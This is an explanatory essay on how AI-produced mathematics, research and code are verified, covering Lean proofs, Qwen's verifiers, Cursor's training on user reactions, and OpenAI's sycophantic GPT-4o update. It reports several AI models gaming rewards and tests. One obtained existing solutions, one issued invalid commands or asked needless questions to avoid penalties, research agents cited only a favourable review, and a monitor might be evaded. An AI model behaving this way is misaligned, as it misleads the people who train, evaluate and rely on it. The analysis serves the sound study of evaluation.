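The mathematician Sophie Huiberts gives the history in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Hirsch asked whether a polyhedron with *n* facets in *d* dimensions always has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*, as the cube does (6 − 3 = 3). In 2010, Francisco Santos constructed a polyhedron with a diameter of 1.05(*n* − *d*). Researchers then turned to a weaker claim, that some polynomial in *n* and *d* bounds the diameter of every polyhedron. OpenAI's result shows that no polynomial does, so no simplex method that only moves along edges between exact corners can be guaranteed to finish in polynomial time.

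Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023), in *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture*, had already verified a counterexample to Hirsch's original conjecture in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. They wrote a program that computes a polyhedron's corners, edges and diameter, and proved the program correct. OpenAI's counterexamples are too large for this computation. According to an AI model that Huiberts consulted, the number of dimensions of the smallest one is a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros. The proof therefore has to establish the diameter by general reasoning, which Lean can check however large the shape is.

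Huiberts had not looked at the proof, but believed the result because OpenAI had published a Lean certificate, the files that let anyone rerun the check. This acceptance adds no evidence beyond the check itself, like a code approval given only because the tests passed. That matters less here because a pass from Lean is much stronger evidence than passing tests.

Huiberts also judged the result's value, which Lean can't do. The result has limited practical relevance because real simplex software doesn't move strictly from corner to corner. One of the software's tricks is to alter the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had recently proved that a simplex method with this trick runs in polynomial time. Together with OpenAI's disproof, this proves that the trick makes the method faster.

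Kalai (2026) welcomed the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. He had led an online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle the conjecture. Another mathematician, Jesús De Loera, is planning an online seminar to study the result. So at least some specialists have accepted the theorem and will try to understand the proof later.

### A true theorem that isn't the intended one

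Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether the statement means what mathematicians had in mind. Suppose someone wants to prove that a purchasing program never overspends, and writes the claim as "budget − spending ≥ 0", with both amounts as natural numbers. A program that spends 3 from a budget of 2 has overspent. But the natural numbers don't include −1, so Lean's subtraction stops at zero, and 2 − 3 = 0. The claim is therefore true for every pair of amounts. Lean accepts the proof, which contains no mistake, but the theorem is no evidence that the program stays within its budget. Writing "spending ≤ budget" would fix the problem, as would using integers, which include negative numbers.

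Word order can distort a statement just as badly. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is that a single polynomial limits the diameter of every polyhedron. The claim that for every polyhedron some polynomial limits its diameter is trivially true, because each polyhedron has a finite diameter and a fixed number counts as a polynomial. In formal notation, the two versions differ only in the order of two symbols and the variables attached to them. Whoever checks the statement also has to check the definitions it uses, such as those of a facet and a diameter.

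This is still far less work than checking the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that Lean has passed 1,000 results and that 20 of them have a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem. A mathematician who rechecks every step of every proof will find none of the 20. If the mathematician instead compares only the statements with the original problems and notices four in five mismatches, four will remain. Once a result has passed Lean, almost all of the remaining risk is in the statement, so human reviewers should spend their time there.

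The reviewer should also be someone other than the system that produced the proof. OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that the model that found the arguments also formalised them in Lean. If the model had misread a problem, its formal statement could contain the same misreading, just as a coding agent's tests can repeat the misunderstanding behind its code. Mowshowitz cautioned that a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the result is the one OpenAI described, though the results were holding up so far.

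The gap grew in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate and that, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. In its release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without Lean proofs could have issues.

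Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs. This is expected, but three cases are weak evidence. About 58% of the results had no complete certificate, so all three withdrawals would have roughly a one-in-five chance of coming from that group even if certificates made no difference. The case for trusting Lean rests on how its kernel works, and these three withdrawals add little to it.

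### Solving a problem and understanding it

A mathematician who needs a theorem only as a step in another proof can rely on Lean and a careful reading of the statement. These checks don't show whether the theorem advances mathematics. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, presents a declaration on that question by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, in The Straits Times, reports that the work took thousands of AI agents 88 hours.

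The medallists argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because a solution was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies aim at the solution itself, and often rush to announce it without isolating the new methods or citing the earlier work behind it. The medallists fear that a flood of statements labelled true or false could stifle new ideas.

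A solved problem was strong evidence of new understanding because solutions almost never appeared without it. If AI systems make solutions without new understanding common, the likelihood ratio falls and a solved problem becomes weaker evidence of understanding, even if every solution is correct.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. It may take a whole community to interpret an AI system's proof, and Nguyen doesn't think that is necessarily a defect.

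The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the people who wrote the parts of that classification presumably understood their own parts, whereas an AI-generated proof can pass Lean before anyone understands any of it. Somebody then has to choose to work through it. OpenAI plans to fund workshops and conferences for this purpose, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and De Loera's seminar has the same aim. But a seminar takes months to absorb a few results, while OpenAI's model produced hundreds, each with about three hours of computing. Nguyen may be right that understanding can follow a proof, but the medallists worry that for most of these proofs it won't.

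### Research questions without a checker

Much research doesn't end in a statement that a program could prove or refute. The researcher has to choose what to measure, decide what would count as an answer and notice when an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this. The agents worked on questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up or remember the answers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

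One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, graphics processors for experiments and web access.

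The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The agents didn't get stuck in a loop of errors, although nine of the eleven collaborators who gave the researchers predictions before the experiment had expected them to. But the researchers still rejected both papers, giving the one on personality traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6.

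They objected mainly to the reasoning. The detector agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent then proposed a simpler detector that closely resembled published methods. The detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes in the data but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

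David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personality traits, objected that the agent seemed to have picked its five traits by hand. The main measurement was also close to circular, because the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait by counting words from a list typical of it. Training on such text could raise the count even if the model's personality had not changed in any deeper way.

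An automated check would probably have passed most of this work, because the code ran and the agents supplied a script to reproduce every result. A program could have detected one disqualifying fault, that both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, but it couldn't have detected that the agents' conclusions didn't follow from their experiments.

AI reviewers could judge the research up to a point. The agents sent their drafts to a copy of the model that acted as a referee and to outside review tools. One tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, but the others were far less favourable. The agents' own referee never recommended acceptance and mostly returned "Weak Reject", a milder verdict than the human experts gave. It found many of the same faults as the experts but listed them among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead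 of starting again. Both agents also cited the one favourable review in their final reports. Using several reviewers gives little protection when the agent can choose which verdict to emphasise.

Both papers were bad, so the experiment could measure only how often the AI reviewers accepted bad work. A referee that rejects everything would have produced the same record as the AI referee. Kirgis and colleagues recognise that nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for the reviewers' verdicts without also knowing how often they accept good work.

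The human verdicts have weaknesses too. These reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, whereas METR hid from its maintainers which patches AI had written. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. There were only two papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the reviews so that others could judge them. A second run on the detector question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the result is better evidence about what automated checks miss than about what current agents can do.

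Ordinary peer review isn't obviously a better test. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the acceptances. If a bad paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submitted 20 of them would have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. An acceptance is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also discloses how many papers were rejected.

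### How OpenAI counts successful research tasks

Companies that use AI agents for research every day can't ask an expert to spend days on each result. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. To estimate its agents' success rate, OpenAI used a classifier (a program that sorts outcomes into categories) and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

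The effect of that omission depends on how many tasks were uncertain and how many of those actually succeeded. Suppose the classifier counts 40 of 100 tasks as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as uncertain. Leaving out the 20 uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 50%. The true rate would be 40% if all 20 had failed and 60% if all had succeeded. The published rate is right only if the uncertain tasks succeeded as often as the others.

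There is reason to doubt that they did. Finished work with a hidden fault is harder to classify as a failure than a crashed program is. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI produce work that looks complete but needs substantial correction. If many of the uncertain tasks were of this kind, leaving them out would make the agents look better than they were. Leaving them out could also make the agents look worse than they were, if researchers often accepted good work without comment and so gave the classifier no evidence of success.

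The classifier can also misjudge the tasks it does count. If it recognised 90% of real successes but also counted 20% of failures as successes, a true success rate of 30% would appear as 41%.

Leaving out uncertain tasks is less likely to mislead readers about a trend than about a single figure. In its second *Research acceleration* report, from November, OpenAI estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Suppose these estimates also left out uncertain tasks, and a fifth of all tasks were uncertain in both months. The true rate would then be between 18% and 38% for March and between 37% and 57% for October. These ranges barely overlap, so the true rate could have failed to rise only if almost every uncertain task had succeeded in March and almost every one had failed in October.

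Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin. Oto nowy zautomatyzowany stażysta OpenAI* (2026). These successes show that people and agents can finish such tasks together, but not that a team could use the agents' work without supervision.

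An average is also a poor guide to a particular piece of work. OpenAI's November estimates of unaided success were 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Taken at face value, these rates give starting odds of nearly 4 to 1 that unaided monitoring work is good, but only 1 to 3 for the code. Acceptance by a reviewer with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, like the invented reviewer of the bug fixes, would raise the odds to about 13 to 1 for the monitoring and slightly better than even for the code.

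## Tests and user reactions as training signals at Qwen and Cursor

Developers use tests and human reactions to train AI systems as well as to judge finished work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more common. If passing tests earns the reward, the model may learn to write better code, or it may learn to pass the tests without solving the task.

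The hypothetical stream of 2,000 bug fixes shows how much gaming the tests can weaken a pass as evidence. The tests passed 95% of the good fixes and 40% of the bad ones. Suppose a model trained on those tests produces the same mix of good and bad fixes, but 80% of its bad ones now pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 2.4 to 1.2. If the reviewer still accepts 70% of the good fixes that pass and 20% of the bad ones, the chance that an accepted fix is bad rises from 4.9% to 9.3%. That exceeds the 9.1% limit that applies when the possible loss is ten times the benefit, so the team should no longer promote these fixes.

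### Three measures of a training signal

The Qwen team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, studied this problem in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), published in June. The team calls anything that supplies a reward a verifier, and judges verifiers on three measures:

- Scalability is how cheaply a verifier can produce rewards in the numbers that training requires.
- Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the reward reflects.
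- Robustness is whether the verifier's judgments hold up on unusual or hostile inputs, and as the model gets better at exploiting them.

According to the Qwen team, most verifiers have only two of these qualities. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they cover little of what the user wants. AI judges are also easy to run at scale and are more faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but too expensive for the number of attempts in training.

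These ratings are rough. The maintainers in METR's study asked for changes to about a third of the human fixes that their own projects had already merged, so expert review is noisy as well as expensive. Qwen's own experiments also give reason to doubt that tests are robust.

### Tests that a model learned to game

Qwen makes training tasks from GitHub pull requests, with the same kind of tests that SWE-bench uses. Tests of this kind don't always match the task. One task's entire description was "do-while loop", but its tests also required support for unrelated operators. Another task's tests accepted only a message that reproduced a spelling mistake.

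Qwen built an AI judge that explores the code and reads the tests to find tasks whose tests don't match their description. On tasks labelled by people, its best version scored 81% on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Training on the tasks that the judge approved improved results on two benchmarks but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tasks were much more common among those that a Qwen model never solved, so a task with no successful attempts may be broken rather than hard.

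Reward gaming was a bigger problem. Qwen had already closed the loopholes it knew about, but the model still sometimes used improper means, such as obtaining an existing solution. Attempts that used them passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts, so rewarding passes encouraged gaming.

The team then added a monitor, which examines the record of each attempt and reduces the reward if it finds signs of gaming. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer looked through recent attempts for new kinds of gaming, and the team added those that recurred to the monitor's list. To measure the effect, the team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. These are the average results:

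| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no gaming detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, gaming detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

About 42% of the first model's passes involved detected gaming, compared with under 1% of the second's. But the first model had the higher overall pass rate on all three benchmarks, so a team that compared only test results would have released the wrong one. The test results didn't reveal the problem during training either, because the first model's pass rate stayed high while its rate of clean solutions fell sharply towards the end.

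The paper's introduction credits this improvement to quality filtering and monitoring together, but the detailed comparison tests only the monitor. A more serious limitation is that the monitor used in training also did the scoring. A model that loses reward whenever the monitor detects gaming can learn to stop gaming, or to game in ways the monitor misses. Both would raise the clean rate in the table. Reading a sample of the supposedly clean solutions, or testing both models where the known kinds of gaming are impossible, could distinguish these outcomes.

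### AI judges of web pages and whole programs

Tests are little help in deciding whether a web page looks right, so Qwen used an AI judge that scores a page's code and screenshots against a checklist averaging 26 items. Over 671 tasks, it ranked eight models in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 is an identical order. But in 15,698 head-to-head comparisons it agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, which is low even if ties explain part of it. Averaging over hundreds of pages cancels out most of the judge's errors, so it is better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether to publish a single page.

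Judges that relied on code and screenshots were also easy to game. Models trained on their scores wrote longer and longer code, which raised the scores. Qwen therefore built an interactive judge that uses the page. A planning model lists actions such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records the results, and a judging model scores the recording against the checklist. Models trained with this judge did better on new tasks, and their code didn't keep getting longer.

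In another experiment, Qwen had a model produce four pages for each task and used the interactive judge to select examples for more training. Human evaluators' score for the model rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on an automated benchmark rose from 1509 to 1545. The human score is better evidence because the interactive judge also scores the automated benchmark. When Qwen had the judge score the same recordings five times, one model's rating varied by 26 points, so the 36-point gain isn't very large.

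Judging a whole program is harder still, because a written specification leaves most details open and thorough testing could take hundreds of tests. Qwen used an evaluator agent that turns the specification into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and scores the program. The team compared the agent's scores with results from the original projects' tests on 104 tasks, with up to four candidate programs per task.

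The evaluator agent sometimes made mistakes such as reading the code without running it, repairing bugs before scoring the program, or excusing failed tests. It picked the best candidate 57.9% of the time at first and 67.4% after Qwen improved the instructions, but adding more rules lowered the rate to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the four evaluator models Qwen tried, picked the best candidate 70.4% of the time. However, the programs it passed averaged only 61.5% on the original tests. Even though some of those tests may reject valid designs, a pass from this evaluator is not enough to justify putting a program into use.

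The evaluator was still useful for choosing training data. A model trained on 9,139 examples that the evaluator had approved scored 23.5 on new tasks, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of random examples. Training on all 19,050 examples did slightly better, at 24.8, so doubling the data helped more than using the evaluator to select examples. A few bad examples among thousands do little harm in training, so a weak evaluator can be good enough for selecting training data and still be unsafe as the only check before promotion.

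### Reading approval and rejection from users' replies

The Qwen team calls users the most faithful verifiers, because they know what they wanted and depend on the result. Users rarely rate responses, so the team inferred ratings from the users' next messages. It collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at the company and a coding assistant. A Qwen model labelled each user reply as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous response, and had to cite the words that justified the label.

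The reply "Revert it" is plainly negative. An engineer who pastes in an error from running the assistant's code, or asks "Did you forget to add the index?", has also rejected the work. A request to add a field "based on this data structure" is positive, because the engineer is building on what the assistant produced.

Moving on to another task counts as neutral, even if the message begins with "okay", because the engineer may have checked the last piece of work and been satisfied, or may never have looked at it. A reply that doesn't mention the work is neutral for the same reason. A change of mind is also neutral, unless the engineer expresses dissatisfaction too. The labelling model had instructions to lean towards neutral when a message was ambiguous. Of the messages after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive.

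Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, interprets moving on differently. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz call it a strong signal that the agent did its job. Qwen's figures give this view some support. In conversations that the labelling model judged successful, 7.6% of replies were negative on average, compared with 60.8% in failed ones. Replies without a complaint were therefore about 2.4 times as common in successful conversations as in failed ones. The true ratio is probably lower, because the same model judged both the replies and the outcomes from the same text, so a complaint could affect both judgments.

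The two companies also use the signal for different purposes. Cursor uses it to compare versions of its software across many users, which works even with a weak signal if the signal errs equally often for each version. Qwen labels each response and trains on the labels. If Qwen counted a user moving on as approval, it would reward a lot of work that nobody had checked.

### What Qwen gained from the replies

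Qwen compared three ways of training on these conversations. The simplest was to have the model imitate every response, whatever the engineer thought of it. The second also imitated everything but gave approved responses a weight of 1.2 and rejected ones a weight of 0.8. The third, Span-KTO, makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. For each response, let

*r* = log(probability under the model in training / probability under a frozen copy)

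and let *z* be a running average of *r*. Training tries to increase σ(β(*r* − *z*)) for approved responses and σ(−β(*r* − *z*)) for rejected ones. Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. The model still learns to imitate neutral responses in the ordinary way.

Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. Compared with plain imitation, it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and the score on an internal benchmark of software work from 14.8% to 28.1%. Reweighting helped less and was easy to get wrong. Giving rejected responses no weight produced an average score of 37.2% on three benchmarks, below the 41.8% from plain imitation. Rejected responses evidently contain a good deal of sound work, so discarding them wastes useful examples.

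These gains show that users' replies contain information worth training on. They don't establish that users are the most faithful verifiers, because Qwen didn't compare training on replies with training on tests for the same work. Most of the benchmarks also use tests to measure whether the model has improved.

Qwen reports that 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations were reasonable, but this figure comes from the labelling model, which read a shortened version of each conversation and didn't run the code. The model could notice when an engineer blamed the assistant unfairly, but it could easily miss a hidden defect that the engineer had missed too. Qwen's instructions warn the model about this risk, using the example of an engineer who glances at the first line of a function and approves it, although the function would call itself forever. The model must not use such an approval as a positive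 example, but it can only follow this rule if it spots the bug.

Of the engineers' complaints, 21.1% were about misunderstood requests, where the user may know something that no test writer does. Another 56.6% were about faulty execution, much of which good tests might have caught. Users are therefore probably the best judges of whether the assistant understood them, but not of whether its code will fail later.

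These users were also senior engineers, and other people's feedback may be less useful. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfactory answer. But training on the feedback improved results on MTBench, a conversation benchmark, and not on a harder one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes the case for users in its title. Even if the title is right, user feedback can still miss hidden faults.

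### Training on customers' reactions at Cursor

Cursor trains models on how its customers react while they work. It began with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *a*, showing a suggestion earns on average

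0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25

so the model should show a suggestion only if *a* is above 25%. This is the promotion rule with a benefit three times the loss, except that "accepted" has replaced "good".

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of work. The main improvement was that they saw fewer unwanted suggestions, as Cursor intended, but the higher acceptance rate isn't evidence that the model wrote better code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes a different problem with the measure, that aiming for a high acceptance rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

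Composer, Cursor's model for coding agents, handles longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from customers' sessions with the current model, converts customers' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automated evaluations on the new version, called a checkpoint, and releases it if they show no significant decline.

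Cursor ran an A/B test of an improved Composer 1.5, giving two versions to different users at the same time. With the improved version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The company gives no margins of error. The faster responses could have made users happier without any improvement in the code. Users' responses also supplied the rewards in training, so the test measured much the same thing the model had learned to improve.

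Acceptance depends on the user as well as the work, but the A/B design deals with this problem by comparing two versions on similar users at the same time. A study described by Cursor found that developers accepted agents' edits about 6% more often for each standard deviation of extra experience. If a product attracts more senior developers, its acceptance rate can therefore rise even though its model hasn't changed.

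### Avoiding bad reactions without doing better work

Composer also avoided bad reactions without improving its work. Cursor originally excluded attempts from training if the model had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, so it wasn't penalized for those failures. Cursor fixed this by counting such attempts as failures. OpenAI's estimate of its agents' success also leaves out uncertain tasks, but omissions do more harm when a model can learn to cause them.

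Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were presumably useful, which made the problem harder to notice. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 are easy and 40 are hard, and that users keep 90% of the edits for easy requests and 30% of those for hard ones. They keep 66 of the 100 edits. If the model instead asks a question whenever a request is hard, users keep 54 of 60 edits. The share kept rises from 66% to 90%, but users keep 12 fewer edits.

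Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is harder to hide with real users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to finish their work will notice it. The clarifying questions only partly support this, because Cursor found the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits, a rate that was falling steeply. A team that watched only the rewards could have mistaken the change for progress.

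### Accepted edits and kept edits

Besides reading users' replies, Cursor measures the Keep Rate, the share of an agent's code that is still in the user's project after a fixed time. Users often accept an edit before running it, and the Keep Rate can also reflect problems found in the following weeks, such as failed tests, faults or colleagues' objections.

Suppose users accept 90% of good edits and 60% of bad ones, so an acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the edit being good. A month later, users still have 90% of the good edits they accepted but only 40% of the bad ones. Overall, they have accepted and kept 81% of good edits and 24% of bad ones, which raises the ratio to about 3.4. Whether users keep an edit is a second test that depends on what happened after the code went into use.

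The Keep Rate can also mislead, because bad code can survive in a part of a program that nobody uses, and good code can be removed when a project changes direction. A model trained on the Keep Rate could learn to make small, safe edits that nobody has reason to remove. The Keep Rate is also measured too late to help a user decide whether to accept an edit, so the user has to rely on tests and review. It can still help a company decide whether to release the next version of the model.

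### Evidence from outside the training

Releasing a checkpoint is a promotion decision, and it needs evidence that wasn't used to train the model. A higher reward doesn't show whether the model improved or exploited a weakness in the reward, because either would raise it. The Qwen model trained without the monitor had better test results than the one trained with it, and Composer could raise its rewards by making fewer edits. OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings in a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

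Cursor's evaluations before release are partly independent of users' reactions. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks that the company draws from its own engineering work and refreshes every few months. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the company also runs controlled experiments with users, because some work looks correct to an automated grader but feels worse to developers. In these experiments, Cursor looks for agreement among several measures instead of trying to improve one.

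An independent evaluation becomes less independent with repeated use. If a team keeps trying versions until one passes, it selects for success on that evaluation, much as training does. Frequent releases also give errors more chances to reach users. A five-hour cycle allows about 34 checkpoints a week. If one in ten were worse than its predecessor and the evaluations missed a fifth of those, about two bad checkpoints would reach users every three weeks. Cursor could replace each one within hours, which would limit the harm, but users might already have accepted faulty edits from it.

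### How often current models cheat

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes tests of how often models exploit weaknesses in the way their work is scored. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Rate of reward gaming |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
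| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, but it pays for the public ones itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

Cheating rates can differ greatly between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11%. The next lowest was 39%, and Grok's was 78%. Mantas Mazeika, one of the benchmark's authors, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

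A team therefore can't use the rate from either benchmark as the chance that a model will game the team's own tests. The rankings are more useful, because they suggest which models' test passes need closer inspection. But passes from a model that ranks low for cheating still need checking. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, and warns that a model can appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited the test.

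## The GPT-4o update that passed user tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, mainly because users in a trial had liked it. Three days after completing the release, the company began to withdraw it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who judge their answers instead of improving the answers. This is reward gaming with human approval as the signal. Qwen and Cursor run the same risk when they train on users' reactions.

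### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company updates its chat models using reinforcement learning with several rewards. These rewards reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model uses memory and included fresher data.

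OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

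candid: 0.8 − 0.3*w*  flattering: 0.6 + 0.3*w*

Flattery scores higher once *w*, the weight of users' ratings, exceeds one third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to *w* are harmless separately, but together they raise it to 0.4 and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that isolates the effect of each change.

User approval had already shaped earlier versions of GPT-4o. In passages that the blogger ziyunli quotes, the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes training on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But users liked them, so engineers kept using the method,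 although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

### The evidence before release

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the April update:

| Evidence | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
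| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Favourable |
| Expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some felt it was slightly off |

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives more detail from interviews with over 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and tested those on some users. Users preferred the answers from the winning version, known internally as HH, and people who had it were more likely to return each day. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily.

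The two accounts differ on how clearly the experts identified the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's managers had a specific warning.

### Why the favourable results prevailed

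OpenAI says a few testers had subjective doubts about the update, but its evaluations and A/B results were good, and the company launched it because users had responded well. OpenAI had done something similar in August 2024, according to its *Model Release Notes*, when it released a GPT-4o update that users tended to prefer but admitted that it couldn't yet describe in detail how the answers differed.

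An A/B test with thousands of people reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for users systematically preferring the fault. Its results therefore don't necessarily outweigh a few experts' impressions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers and trusted the model more. A sycophantic update is thus likely to do well in an A/B test.

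Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidate updates are sound and 100 are sycophantic. Users favour 60% of the sound updates and 90% of the sycophantic ones, leaving 540 sound and 90 sycophantic. User approval therefore raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to 14.3%. Of these, experts object to 20% of the sound updates and 60% of the sycophantic ones, or 108 and 54. An update that users favour and experts doubt therefore has a one-in-three chance of being sycophantic. Under the promotion rule, OpenAI should release such an update only if the possible loss is less than twice the benefit.

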